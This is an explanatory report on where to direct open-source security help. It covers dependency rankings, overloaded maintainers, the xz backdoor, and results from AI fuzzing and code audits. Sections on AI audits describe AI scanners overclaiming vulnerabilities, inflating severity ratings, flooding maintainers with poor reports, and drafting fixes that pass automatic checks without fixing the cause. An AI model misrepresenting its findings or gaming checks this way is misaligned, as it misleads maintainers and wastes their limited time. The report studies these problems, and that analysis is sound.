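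Suppose that all the packages in the invented case were on PyPI, and that the quiet text parser scored 0 and the busy web framework 10. Raising the parser's score to 10 would have an impact of 10 × 7, or 70, counting the parser and its six dependents. The framework is already at the maximum, so it would gain nothing. The model therefore ranks the parser above the framework, whereas the Criticality Score put it well behind. In the decline scenario, the framework and its two dependents give an impact of 30 in size. The parser has no impact in that scenario because its score cannot fall any further, even though an attacker could still do a great deal of damage through it.

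The researchers found that 730 packages, 0.1% of the total, accounted for about 80% of the modelled impact in both scenarios. None of 10,000 random selections of the same size accounted for nearly as much. They also compared these packages with the 730 ranked highest by PageRank and with the packages supported by three existing funding schemes. These are Tidelift, which pays maintainers from customer subscriptions, the Ecosyste.ms fund, which pools money from organisations, and GitHub Sponsors, which handles donations to developers.

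| Selection | Packages | Share of improvement | Share of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own choice | 730 | 80% | 82% |
| Highest by PageRank | 730 | 70% | 85% |
| Ecosyste.ms fund | 97 | 26% | 38% |
| Tidelift (full support only) | 277 | 23% | 39% |
| GitHub Sponsors (at least one donation) | 20,433 | 28% | 37% |

The model's choice was bound to do well, because the researchers selected those packages for their high impact and then judged them by the same measure. The operators of the Ecosyste.ms fund also choose packages by dependency data, as they explain in *showing our work* (2026). The fund achieved about a third of the improvement of the model's choice with 13% as many packages, so a fair comparison would need the model's best 97 packages.

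PageRank is the only alternative in the table with the same number of packages, and it did slightly better in the decline scenario. Yet 305 of its 730 packages were not in the model's choice, so changing from PageRank to another reasonable measure would replace about two-fifths of the list on PyPI. The blog post *centrality is not vitality* (2026) criticises researchers for treating PageRank as the whole definition of criticality, which it says they do partly for convenience.

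Tsakpinis and colleagues openly assume that a distant dependent counts as much as a direct one and that impacts can be added together. They describe the scores of 0 and 10 as limits for comparison, not as predictions of what support would achieve, and they did not observe the results of any real funding. The model also leaves out use by industry. It has a further gap for security because the Maintained score, like the Criticality Score, rises with activity whether or not that activity makes anyone safer.

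### What the data leave out

Much of the most important code is missing from the data behind these rankings. Tatschner, Heinl and colleagues (2025), in *Tracking Down Software Cluster Bombs*, mapped 82,011 packages in NixOS, a Linux distribution whose records include system libraries as well as language-specific packages. They ranked the packages with an algorithm related to PageRank and examined 165 of the top 200. More than half of those were written in C. Records for a single language, like those Pfeiffer used, miss system libraries. Tatschner and colleagues could not fill the gap with OpenSSF's tools, because those tools work with GitHub and the communities of many important projects, including the Linux kernel, are based elsewhere.

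Some C libraries are also hidden inside Python packages. Developers often include a ready-made copy of the library in their package, and ordinary Python dependency data do not show it. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) presents a method that identifies these copies and their versions, then traces whether a Python program can reach a flawed function inside them. An upstream fix to the C library does not help the program's users until the package's developer replaces the copy.

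Even a wider dependency map can produce rankings that don't match the harm a flaw would do. In the NixOS data, the text editor Emacs had 5,951 dependents and the documentation tool Texinfo had 6,028, while curl had 663. Few people would expect a flaw in Emacs to do nine times as much harm as one in curl. Haskell was the second most common language among the top packages, although it is not widely used for Linux system software. Tatschner and colleagues explain that Haskell developers split basic functions into many small packages, which pushes those packages up the ranking.

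Download counts have the opposite weakness, since they miss software that reaches people by other routes. Nesbitt, who runs the Ecosyste.ms data service, describes a dashboard that showed 10,467 downloads of curl in a year, whereas Stenberg estimates many billions of installations. The figure came from Nesbitt's own service and was correct for the few channels that publish download counts, but most people get curl with their operating system or inside another product. Automated systems can also inflate the counts by downloading the same package repeatedly, which was one reason PyPI stopped publishing official download figures.

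Even an accurate count of users would not show how many are at risk. *State of Dependency Management* describes a flaw in Apache Commons Text, a Java library, that affected only programs using one particular part of the library.

The Maintained check, which scores activity, has a similar problem. *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026) cites research on containers (programs packaged with what they need to run) in which 69% of the dependencies scored 0 for maintenance. Some of those projects may be abandoned and others finished, but the score doesn't distinguish them.

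Activity can also hide danger, as it did with xz-utils. OpenSSF labelled these compression tools "riskiest", but Nesbitt found them ranked 254th of 428, with 6 points, in the 2015 census's published spreadsheet. The formula gave no points for a shortage of contributors because xz-utils had five the previous year, though Nesbitt says one exhausted person did the work. An attacker later offered to help and became another active contributor, which the census's rules treated as a good sign. The attacker then gained a maintainer's powers and added a backdoor, which was discovered in 2024.

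### Is a rough list better than none?

People who use these rankings know they are rough. Plate considers the Criticality Score and Census II together a reasonable starting point, but stresses that each organisation still has to judge its own dependencies. The PyPI study supports a modest version of this view. Its model may misorder the top 730 packages, but any of them is likely to matter more than a package picked at random from the other 718,000.

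The 2015 census allows a longer test because its results are more than ten years old. Its top-ranked project was libexpat, a library that reads XML documents and no longer seemed to be maintained. Libexpat received money from the Core Infrastructure Initiative and is now active again. Nesbitt thinks a security engineer on each of the top 50 projects would have caught real problems, since many of those projects went on to have serious flaws. That is encouraging, but his judgement relies on known flaws, and nobody has checked 50 lower-ranked projects in the same way.

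The 428 projects did not include sudo or polkit, which control who can act as administrator on Linux, so better ordering would not have helped either one. Each already contained a serious flaw that was found years later. The sudo flaw dated from 2011 and the polkit flaw from 2009. Someone who reviews only the entries on a list will not notice such omissions.

Nesbitt advises looking at the measures but not sorting by them, because people stop reading the lower half. In 2015 a reviewer wrote beside xz-utils that it was "vital", that a flaw could be very serious and that only a few people worked on it. The reviewer was right, but the comment was in the 254th row. The census ranked libxml2 higher, in 148th place, and correctly noted that the library was widely used and had few contributors, but help did not follow. In 2025 its only maintainer stepped down, having said that dealing with security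 reports had become an unpaid part-time job.

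## How much security work can maintainers take on?

Many widely used components have only one maintainer, as libxml2 did, and a volunteer may have just a few hours a week for everything the project needs. Even curl, which has a team of experienced maintainers and enough paying customers for some of them to work on it full time, struggled to keep up with security reports in 2026.

### How many people look after a component

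Zimmermann (2020), in *A first look at an emerging model of community organizations*, estimated how many useful packages depend on one person. Using data from Libraries.io, he narrowed 2.5 million packages on GitHub to about 50,000. He left out tiny packages and kept those that at least two active projects with different owners used directly. Where one repository produced many packages, he counted only the one with the most dependents.

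Of these, 18% had a single contributor. The number with a single maintainer was harder to determine, because GitHub does not show who has permission to change a project's code. Zimmermann instead counted the people to whom a project can assign tasks, which includes everyone with that permission. A third of the packages belonged to organisations with at least two public members. Among the rest, only a third had two or more people who could receive tasks. These figures imply that about 45% of the packages, or roughly 22,000, had just one person who could accept changes. The true share may be higher, because some of the people he counted could not accept changes.

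The data are old, and two dependent projects is a low threshold, so many of these packages may matter little for security. But the shortage also affects important packages, and many of the most central ones in Pfeiffer's study had a truck factor of one. Truck factor concerns who knows the code, while Zimmermann studied who can publish it. A project with dozens of knowledgeable contributors may still be unable to release a fix if the one person with publishing access stops responding.

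Zimmermann also cites a study of about 1,900 popular projects. Fewer than half of those that lost their key developers survived. A contributor usually took over the projects that survived. These contributors said getting repository access was a significant obstacle when the old maintainers no longer responded.

Surveys suggest that many maintainers have little time to spare. Tidelift's 2024 *State of the Open Source Maintainer Report* surveyed more than 400 maintainers. About 60% were unpaid, and about 60% had quit a project or considered it. Security took up 11% of their time, up from 4% in 2021. Tidelift sells paid maintenance, so it has an interest in these results, and maintainers with complaints may have been more likely to respond. But the Linux Foundation survey that Zorz covered in October 2026 found that maintainers of large projects now rank burnout as their top concern.

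### How the load has grown

Curl is the best-documented case, because Stenberg regularly publishes figures about the security reports it receives. The project began paying rewards for these reports in April 2019. The scheme paid out over $100,000 and led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026). For years, more than 15% of reports were real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people sent in AI slop and other poor reports, some of which took a long time to disprove. Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

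Other projects had less trouble at that point. Figures from HackerOne, which hosted the scheme, showed that reports to Ruby, Node and Rails had stayed level or fallen slightly over the previous year.

By April, the share of reports that described real vulnerabilities had recovered to 15 to 16%, and the project was receiving reports at about twice the 2025 rate (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). When Stenberg asked on social media whether others saw the same trend, people from at least 27 other projects said they did, including Ruby, Python and Firefox. Stenberg calls the poll unscientific, and people who had not seen the trend may not have replied.

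In May, curl was getting more than one security report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024. Stenberg was spending almost every working day on them, and he writes in *The pressure* (2026) that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

The load was still growing in November, when a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The project had asked to join the service, and Stenberg (2026) reasons in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that other people would probably have found and reported the same problems separately. That month Stenberg counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in curl so far in 2026, almost as many as the reward scheme had produced in nearly seven years.

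The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has far more developers than curl, but its private security mailing list was also overloaded. On 9 May, kernel developer Willy Tarreau proposed new reporting rules because the security team was handling far more messages than necessary (Tarreau 2026, patch note *Documentation*). Eight days later Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" and complained that people were spending all their time forwarding messages or explaining that a flaw had been fixed weeks ago (announcement quoted in LWN, *Kernel prepatch 7.1-rc4*).

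The OpenSSL team told Poireault in August that it receives roughly 70 messages a month, including general enquiries as well as reports of flaws. Someone still has to read each message to tell which it is.

### False reports, duplicates and true reports

Maintainers lose time to incorrect reports, duplicate reports, and valid reports that take skilled work. Each problem needs a different remedy.

Ending rewards may have reduced false reports at curl. For most of February, the project offered no money and took reports through GitHub instead of HackerOne. It received only eight reports and confirmed one, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 27 February 2026. But the move to GitHub may also have put people off, since new reports came in as soon as curl returned to HackerOne. Slop stayed rare after that, perhaps because the AI models had improved. The number of reports soon reached a record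 without any rewards, so money was not the only reason people sent them.

Another remedy is to ask for proof. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* requires a reproducer (a script or set of steps that triggers the problem) and tells people to test it before they send a report. Someone else can also check reports before they reach maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects.

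Many reports now describe a real bug but wrongly call it a vulnerability. Curl's maintainers judged 5 of the 45 claims from Anthropic's scanner to be vulnerabilities and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one proposed replacing safe code with code that had the reported flaw. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of the batch, compared with about 43% of reports earlier in the year. Curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, which lowered the number confirmed.

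A written threat model can help here by stating what a project protects, whom it trusts and what lies outside its responsibility. The Linux kernel documentation asks people to have their AI tools read the kernel's threat model before they report anything. It also says that most reports to the security team describe ordinary bugs that belong on the public lists.

Private reporting makes duplicates more likely, because people cannot see what others have already sent. AISLE, a company that looks for flaws with AI, says several other groups independently reported one of the OpenSSL flaws it had found. The kernel's security team finds that several researchers often report the same AI-discovered bug on the same day, so the kernel's rules require people to treat any bug they found with AI as already public. They should still keep the reproducer private unless a maintainer asks for it.

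Curl has moved partly in the same direction. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity on its public issue list (Stenberg 2026, *Scrutinize our assessments*). This covers most reports, because the team could quickly rate over 90% of recent ones as below high severity. Anyone can now help to assess a report or check a proposed fix, but attackers also learn about these flaws before a corrected version is out. Stenberg accepts that risk for minor flaws, but says that openness does not reduce the total work on each report, though it may spread that work over more people.

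Reports of real flaws take the most skill to handle. Stenberg says maintainers have to verify the claim, judge how serious it is, write a fix, find out when the bug first appeared, write an advisory, and discuss all this with the finder and the rest of the team. Stenberg told a meeting in October that better reports take longer to assess, but that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. A suggested fix therefore saves only part of the work. A few of the fixes suggested by Anthropic's scanner were almost exactly right, but more often the maintainers had to work out the fix themselves.

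Maintainers can't simply ignore minor flaws either. If curl refuses a CVE number for a real vulnerability, the finder can appeal, and someone else in the CVE Program will issue one. Other organisations then have to deal with the CVE record, however unlikely an attack is.

Suppose that the text parser in the invented case has a maintainer with 20 hours a month for security, who receives twelve reports:

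| Kind of report | Number | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Duplicate | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| True | 3 | 8 | 24 |
| All | 12 | | 38 |

Perfect screening would remove the false reports and duplicates, saving 14 hours. The three true reports would still take 24 hours, four more than the maintainer has. If including a short summary, a working reproducer and a tested fix with each report halved that work, the maintainer could handle all three in 12 hours. Without screening, though, the false reports and duplicates would bring the total to 26 hours, so this maintainer needs both screening and better reports.

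### A month without reports

Projects can also limit how many reports they accept. Curl refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts. The announcement, Stenberg's *curl summer of bliss* (2026), said the maintainers needed rest after four months of heavy pressure.

The maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to reviewing new features and improving neglected code. Stenberg (2026) reports in *What the bliss taught us* that no emergency arose during the month and that several other projects took a break too. But the post came out on the day reports resumed, when nobody could know whether attackers had found anything in the meantime. A pause also doesn't reduce the number of flaws in the code. Stenberg expected a backlog of reports in August, with more duplicates than usual.

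### The xz backdoor

An exhausted maintainer can be a security weakness even if the code is sound. Lasse Collin had maintained the xz-utils compression tools largely alone for many years. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful changes. The following spring, other accounts complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over some control. Many investigators believe these accounts and Jia Tan were part of the same operation.

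Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited how much he could do, and reminded the critics that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Jia Tan gradually took on more of the work and was publishing releases by 2023. Versions released in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor, a hidden way in for an attacker.

Some versions of Linux use another library to load part of xz into OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to machines remotely. The backdoor could therefore have let someone with the right secret key run commands on those machines. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were slightly slower than usual, investigated, and announced the backdoor on 29 March 2024. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux distributions but few of the stable versions that most servers run.

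A search for accidental flaws in xz would not have prevented the backdoor. Jia Tan had legitimate access, and part of the backdoor was in the release files but not in the public source code. Reproducible releases might have exposed the difference if someone had compared the release files with the source.

The xz case also complicates the usual advice to find a second maintainer for every important project, because xz's second maintainer was the attacker. Lending a project a known, paid engineer avoids much of the risk that a tired maintainer takes by accepting the first capable volunteer. The complaints on the mailing list worked because Collin had no time to spare. A flood of valid AI reports could put other maintainers under similar pressure, even if the senders all mean well.

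### Does paying maintainers improve security?

There is little evidence on whether money makes projects more secure. In Tidelift's 2024 survey, paid maintainers were 55% more likely than unpaid ones to follow important security and maintenance practices. Pay may give them time for this work, but well-run projects may also attract money more easily.

*How to Not Get Rich* (Overney, Meinicke, Kästner and Vasilescu, 2020) identified 25,885 GitHub projects that asked for donations, and found no clear evidence that the money changed how active a project was. Donations could still improve security, because a project can spend them on an audit without making many more changes to its code. But the finding suggests that funders shouldn't expect small gifts to work like a salary.

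OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) gives some results from a more recent Linux Foundation survey of 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects. Only 30% of teams have a dedicated group or role for AI threats. Of those teams, 43% fix most new security alerts right away, compared with 23% of the others. This is a correlation, and teams that can afford a specialist probably have other advantages too. The survey also covers many companies that use components, so we can learn only a little from it about the volunteers who write them.

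OpenSSL and libexpat received money from the Core Infrastructure Initiative, while libxml2 got no comparable help. Their histories fit the idea that funding keeps projects going, but three cases with no comparison group aren't enough to tell how much harm the money prevented.

Money is also very unevenly spread. In 2024, the Linux Foundation brought in $292 million, while the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j, brought in $2.4 million (Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*). Most users of open-source software pay nothing, since they get the same code whether or not they pay.

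Curl's pause in July was a small test of whether users would pay when free help stopped. Paying customers kept their service throughout, but no new ones signed up. Stenberg concluded that companies using curl were not worried. Another possible reason is that the project announced the pause only two weeks ahead, and large companies rarely arrange a new contract that quickly.

### Should the most fragile projects come first?

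There is a good case for hardening projects with few maintainers first. They're more likely to leave a flaw unfixed, and their maintainers can become targets, as happened with xz. The 2015 census favoured such projects for much the same reasons.

But reports achieve little until someone can assess them and review a fix. If a team like curl's needed a month off, one volunteer is unlikely to cope with 45 reports in a single email. Finding flaws has caused a similar problem for banks. Quincy Castro, head of security at the software company Chainguard, told Poireault that banks had used advanced AI models to find flaws "they are not equipped to fix".

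If several researchers with the same tools find a bug on the same day, an attacker can probably find it too, so keeping it secret would not protect users. When nobody has time to fix a flaw, the project needs help quickly, and that help has to include someone who can fix it.

So fragile projects can be first in line for staff and money without being the first to be scanned. For the text parser, a funder might begin by paying the current maintainer for more hours and lending a trusted engineer to review changes. An audit could follow, at a pace the two of them can manage. Stenberg paced the 45 reports in a similar way, adding them to curl's public list over several days to soften the impact on the team. He advises anyone who finds several problems to ask the maintainers how they want to receive them. When he wrote his post, 11 of the reported bugs still needed a fix.

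An extra scan is more useful on a large, well-staffed project, because its maintainers can act on the results. Curl's worst flaw in a long time was found this way. A researcher at Anthropic reported it on 15 September, and Stenberg says the security team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. A spare-time maintainer with a long queue might not have opened the report that day.

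Having only one maintainer does not alone make a project important. The kernel's rules suggest that if a single person maintains a file and nobody has changed it for over a year, hardly anyone probably uses it, so a report isn't worth that person's time. This makes sense for old drivers, whose users disappear along with the hardware, but it would be a mistake for the text parser, which is just as inactive and has users everywhere. Defenders need to check how widely people use a component before they treat its inactivity as a sign that it is or isn't important.

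Zimmermann describes what users can do when a project has no maintainers left. They can stop using the component or switch to another, which may be expensive. They can keep a corrected copy inside their own product, but then every team has to repeat the work. Or someone can start a fork, a separate version under new maintainers, and persuade other users to move to it.

A fork reaches users faster if it can take over the old package's name, because users then receive it as an ordinary update. Package sites differ on how long to wait before allowing this. SourceForge, a hosting site, used to give an owner 90 days to respond, while the guidelines for CPAN, the main archive of Perl packages, informally suggested a year. A year is a long time to leave a known flaw unfixed, but a quick handover could give a stranger the kind of access that took Jia Tan more than a year to get.

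## What have AI fuzzing and code audits found?

AI tools have found thousands of real bugs in open-source software, some in code that experts had tested for years. The people who assess these bugs differ widely on how many are vulnerabilities and how many of those are serious.

### How an AI audit works

Auditors first choose which code to examine. They can give a model a whole project or only a recent change, and direct it to the parts that handle untrusted data. An audit of the text parser in the invented case might start with the functions that first read a document, because an attacker could reach them by sending a file. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a tool that automates some of this by mapping a project's code and identifying likely targets for attack.

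The model then looks for possible flaws. It may read the code and compare what a function does with its documentation, or it may set up and run tests. Fuzzing needs a harness, a small program that passes inputs to the code under test, and it works better when it starts with some realistic sample inputs. Models can write both the harness and the sample inputs. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of an AI security contest, describes systems that combine reading and fuzzing. The fuzzer records which parts of the program its inputs have reached, and the model writes new inputs for the parts they have missed.

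At this point each possible flaw is only a candidate finding. To reproduce it, the auditor runs the program with an input that should trigger the problem and checks that the program fails. This works well for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not touch, because developers can build a version that stops and reports any such access. It works less well for mistakes such as showing one patient's booking to another, because the program keeps running normally and someone has to know what it was supposed to do.

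Judging severity means estimating what an attacker could gain and how easily, which the code alone often can't show. A flaw that crashes a text parser may hardly matter if only a trusted administrator can supply the input, but the same flaw could take a clinic's booking system offline if patients can upload documents. A written threat model supplies some of the missing information.

Finally, the model drafts a fix. Automatic checks can confirm that the program still builds, that the triggering input no longer causes a failure and that the project's own tests still pass, but a bad fix can pass all three. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI agents a set of known flaws and had two people independently review the 110 fixes that passed the automatic checks. The reviewers rejected 46. Some rejected fixes stopped the crash without correcting its cause, and others changed what the program did. The agents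 used a model from February 2025, so current models may do better.

### OSS-Fuzz and Big Sleep

Google started OSS-Fuzz in 2016 as a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects on Google's computers and reports failures to the maintainers. It accepts established projects, and weighs how exposed they are to remote attack and how many users and other projects depend on them. By May 2025, Google credited the service with helping to find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in about 1,000 projects.

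A fuzzer can only test code that a harness reaches, and for years people had to write each harness. In 2023 Google began using language models to write them. It reported in November 2024 that this had uncovered 26 new vulnerabilities, including one in OpenSSL that had probably been there for two decades. The existing human-written harnesses could not have reached it.

Big Sleep, a joint project of two Google research teams, works more like a human researcher. The model reads code, suggests a possible flaw and tests for it with ordinary programming tools. In late 2024, Big Sleep found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database, which the developers fixed before it reached an official release. In August 2025, Google announced a first batch of 20 Big Sleep findings, mostly in open-source software.

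These counts cover only successes, not the flaws the tools missed. Misses are hard to measure in real software because nobody knows how many flaws it contains.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge got around this problem by planting flaws. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the contest from 2023 to 2025 with a sister agency for health research. In the final, systems from seven teams had about 143 hours to find and fix flaws in real C and Java projects without human help. Organisers had planted 63 flaws in the code. They modelled most of these on past vulnerabilities but wrote them by hand, so that AI models could not have seen the answers in training.

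The systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and fixed 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 37% of the planted flaws. In the final, they also found 18 real flaws. Zhang and colleagues later studied the contest's records and counted 25 real flaws in 10 projects, 12 of them patched.

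DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. This is not the cost per flaw, because DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* explains that a task could be demonstrating a flaw, fixing it, assessing someone else's report or correctly linking these results together. The teams spent $359,000 on computing in total, including $82,000 on language models. That comes to about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws, planted and real, in DARPA's count. Several teams often found the same flaw, so a single system might have cost less to run per flaw. But the total leaves out the salaries of the people who built the systems.

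Zhang and colleagues also checked how much of this needed AI. They ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same projects three times, for up to six hours each.

| Language | Planted flaws | Found by ordinary fuzzing | Found only by the AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 | 8 |
| Java | 23 | 4 | 14 |
| Both | 63 | 34 | 22 |

The researchers ran the fuzzer only on harnesses that could reach a planted flaw, and the organisers had made many of the C flaws easy to find because they also wanted to test how well flaws were fixed. So the table does not show that ordinary fuzzing finds three-quarters of the flaws in real C code, but it does show where AI helped most. A fuzzer makes mostly random changes to its inputs, which rarely produce a valid spreadsheet or get past a check that expects a particular pattern. A model can read the code to work out what input is needed, then write it.

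Engineering mattered as much as clever methods. Two of the leading systems stopped working partway through the final, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system running basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

After the final, DARPA offered the teams further prizes for finding and fixing flaws in important software. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The prize money works out at $10,000 per flaw, which doesn't show what the work cost. The finalists told the same outlet their tools were far cheaper than those of the large AI companies. Trent Brunson of the security firm Trail of Bits, which came second, said a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on model use without realising it and get little of value. The finalists compete with the AI companies for this work, so they have a reason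 to stress the price.

### Anthropic's scan of open-source code

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, gives selected organisations access to the company's strongest models for defensive work. Anthropic also uses the models to scan open-source projects itself, and by May it had covered more than 1,000. It passed many of the findings that its model, Claude Mythos Preview, had rated high or critical to six outside security firms. The firms tried to reproduce each one and judged its severity again. Anthropic gave these results in May:

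| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of these, reviewed | 1,752 |
| Of those reviewed, judged real | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Of those reviewed, judged high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |

Anthropic estimated from this that the scan had found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws, or 62.4% of 6,202. The estimate assumes that the unreviewed findings are as accurate as the reviewed ones. If the reviewers began with the most convincing findings, the true number would be lower.

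By 2 November the list had grown to 37,966 candidates of all severities, of which the firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%, according to Anthropic. Five out of six candidates had therefore not been through outside review. Anthropic had sent 5,087 findings to the maintainers of 680 projects, and 3,225 of these went out without the firms' check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. The 94.2% says nothing about those. (Maintainers had fixed 629 of the reported findings, as far as Anthropic knew.)

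Even the simple totals are uncertain. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* says the November update lowered three of them, including the number of findings reported, because the company discovered that many findings duplicated its own earlier ones.

### Audits by Apache and Trail of Bits

Anthropic chose the code for its own scan, but maintainers know much more about what their software is supposed to do. The Apache Software Foundation, the home of Log4j, used that knowledge when it scanned 230 of its repositories over three days in August 2026. Its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes how 75 project committees, responsible for more than 180 repositories, first drew up threat models. The foundation's security team then checked the threat models against the code.

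Scans with a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less than scans without one. The model spent less effort rediscovering decisions that the developers had already written down. Maintainers could also use the threat models to limit the results to findings that were in scope. The saving excludes the volunteers' time, which might have cost more than the computing if anyone had paid for it, but a threat model can be reused for many scans.

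The foundation reports that false positives were low, but gives no figures for them or for the number of flaws found. Anthropic donated the computing capacity. The reports listed flaws in the order a maintainer should deal with them, given how people run the software, so a flaw with a high severity rating could come low on the list if it was in code that nobody reaches.

A model can also do much of the preparation for a fuzzing campaign. *Introducing Patch the Planet*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports on the first week of a project with OpenAI in which the firm's engineers worked with the maintainers of 19 open-source projects. The engineers asked an OpenAI model to find remotely exploitable flaws in a heavily reviewed C library, without telling it how. In under a day, the model built a complete fuzzing set-up, with special builds, harnesses for a dozen entry points, and sample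 inputs taken from the library's tests. Trail of Bits estimates that one of its experts would have needed two to three weeks.

This is one example, and the estimate comes from a firm that sells security work and was partnering with the model's maker. It also measures how long the set-up took, not how many serious flaws it found. Still, even if an expert could do it in a single week, the saving is large. Tyler Nighswander of Theori, which finished third in DARPA's contest, told Cybersecurity Dive that AI can now do in hours an assessment that once took several people six months. Theori sells such a tool, but Apache's 230 scans in three days suggest that at least the claim about speed is right.

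Trail of Bits had good results from two other ways of choosing where to look. It used old CVE records to search for similar mistakes elsewhere, and it compared several cryptographic libraries that follow the same standard. When two libraries treat the same input differently, at least one may be wrong, and the auditor has a specific place to start.

### What counts as an accurate finding?

Suppose that an AI audit of a text parser reports ten possible flaws. Reviewers decide that one is wrong, two are already known, and four can happen only if the program using the parser ignores its documented rules. The remaining three are new vulnerabilities that the maintainer should fix. The audit was 90% accurate if we count every real flaw, but only 30% if we count just the new ones that need fixing.

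Anthropic's 94.2% counts every real flaw, including those already reported and those the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because they fall outside the project's threat model. The firms decide whether a flaw is real before the maintainer has seen the report. Anthropic advises treating the figure as only one indication of the scan's impact, and considers the number of fixes more reliable, though slower to appear. The company sells the models that produced the findings, and it chose and engaged the firms that checked them.

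Curl's maintainers apply a stricter test. In May they received a Mythos scan that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and they accepted one, rating it low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl already documented and one was an ordinary bug. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, sees this as a reason to question Anthropic's accuracy figure. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data and helps customers decide which vulnerabilities to fix first.

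The larger batch that curl received in November makes the difference in definitions clearer. It came from OSS Scanner, a free service for projects that want frequent scans. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* explains that these reports go out without human review. As described above, the maintainers accepted 5 of its 45 claimed vulnerabilities and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs. These are the main figures side by side:

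| Findings | Judged by | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,376 from Anthropic's scan | Outside firms | Any real flaw, including known ones | 94.2% |
| 5 from curl's May scan | Curl's maintainers | Vulnerabilities | 20% |
| 45 from curl's November scan | Curl's maintainers | Vulnerabilities | 11% |
| The same 45 | Curl's maintainers | Any real bug | 91% |

In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg calls the November reports high in quality but "way too eager" to claim vulnerabilities. Curl's maintainers too have an interest in how the reports are classified, because every vulnerability they accept means extra work, and they had recently raised their standard for accepting one.

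Definitions do not fully explain the May result, though. Only two of those five findings described any real bug. If 94% of findings were real in every project, the chance of getting two or fewer out of five would be about one in 500. A more likely explanation is that curl had few flaws left to find, because its maintainers had already fixed two to three hundred bugs that other AI tools had pointed out. Suppose a scan of any project this size raises three false alarms. If it also finds 47 real flaws, 94% of its findings will be real, but if it finds only two, that share will fall to 40%, even though the tool is no worse. We should therefore expect AI audits to look less accurate on well-tested code, and a funder should not assume that a figure from 680 projects applies to any one of them.

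Garrity's further argument is weaker. When he examined Anthropic's public ledger of its findings, about five months into the project, it contained 247 withdrawn or duplicate entries and only 202 fixed ones. We can infer little from this comparison about how many findings were wrong, because fixes take time and Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when someone edits its details and a new entry replaces it.

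### Are the flaws as serious as the models claim?

Garrity's figures on severity are more useful. Of the findings in the ledger that both Claude and the project's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. He does not say how many findings this covers.

Much of the 91.5% comes from how Anthropic chose what to report. In May, Claude had rated only 27% of all its candidates high or critical, but Anthropic prioritises those when it reports findings to maintainers, so the sample contains mostly flaws that Claude rated as serious. Second scores for cases selected for their high first scores should be lower on average, even if the first scorer doesn't generally exaggerate, because the selection favours cases where the first score happened to be too high.

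The gap still matters because maintainers mostly see the selected findings and have to correct the ratings. The two percentages also imply that maintainers upheld at most 56% of Claude's high and critical ratings, since 51.3 is 56% of 91.5. In May, the outside firms agreed with 69% of the high and critical ratings among findings they considered real. The samples differ, and maintainers' ratings usually come from published advisories, so flaws that a maintainer thought too minor to announce may be missing. But both sources suggest that roughly a third to a half of the findings Claude rates as serious are less serious than that.

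Trail of Bits had a similar experience with OpenAI's models. It says that models tend to rate everything as critical without explicit guidance. Threat models and severity criteria written for the particular project helped most, along with a file telling the AI which of these to read. Garrity suspects that better instructions would help Claude too. VulnCheck's business depends on customers who need help judging severity, so it benefits if other ratings look unreliable, but the firms that Anthropic engaged also found a gap in the same direction.

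Defenders can use a model's severity ratings to decide which findings a person should check first. The ratings do not justify postponing other work, and counts of unreviewed "high or critical" flaws are a poor basis for comparing projects.

### Which kinds of code yield the most?

Most of the flaws Anthropic has published so far are memory errors. By November its dashboard listed about 95 public CVE records, and around two-thirds were for reading or writing outside the proper area of memory or using memory the program had already released. These errors are typical of C and C++, but C libraries may not be the best place to look.

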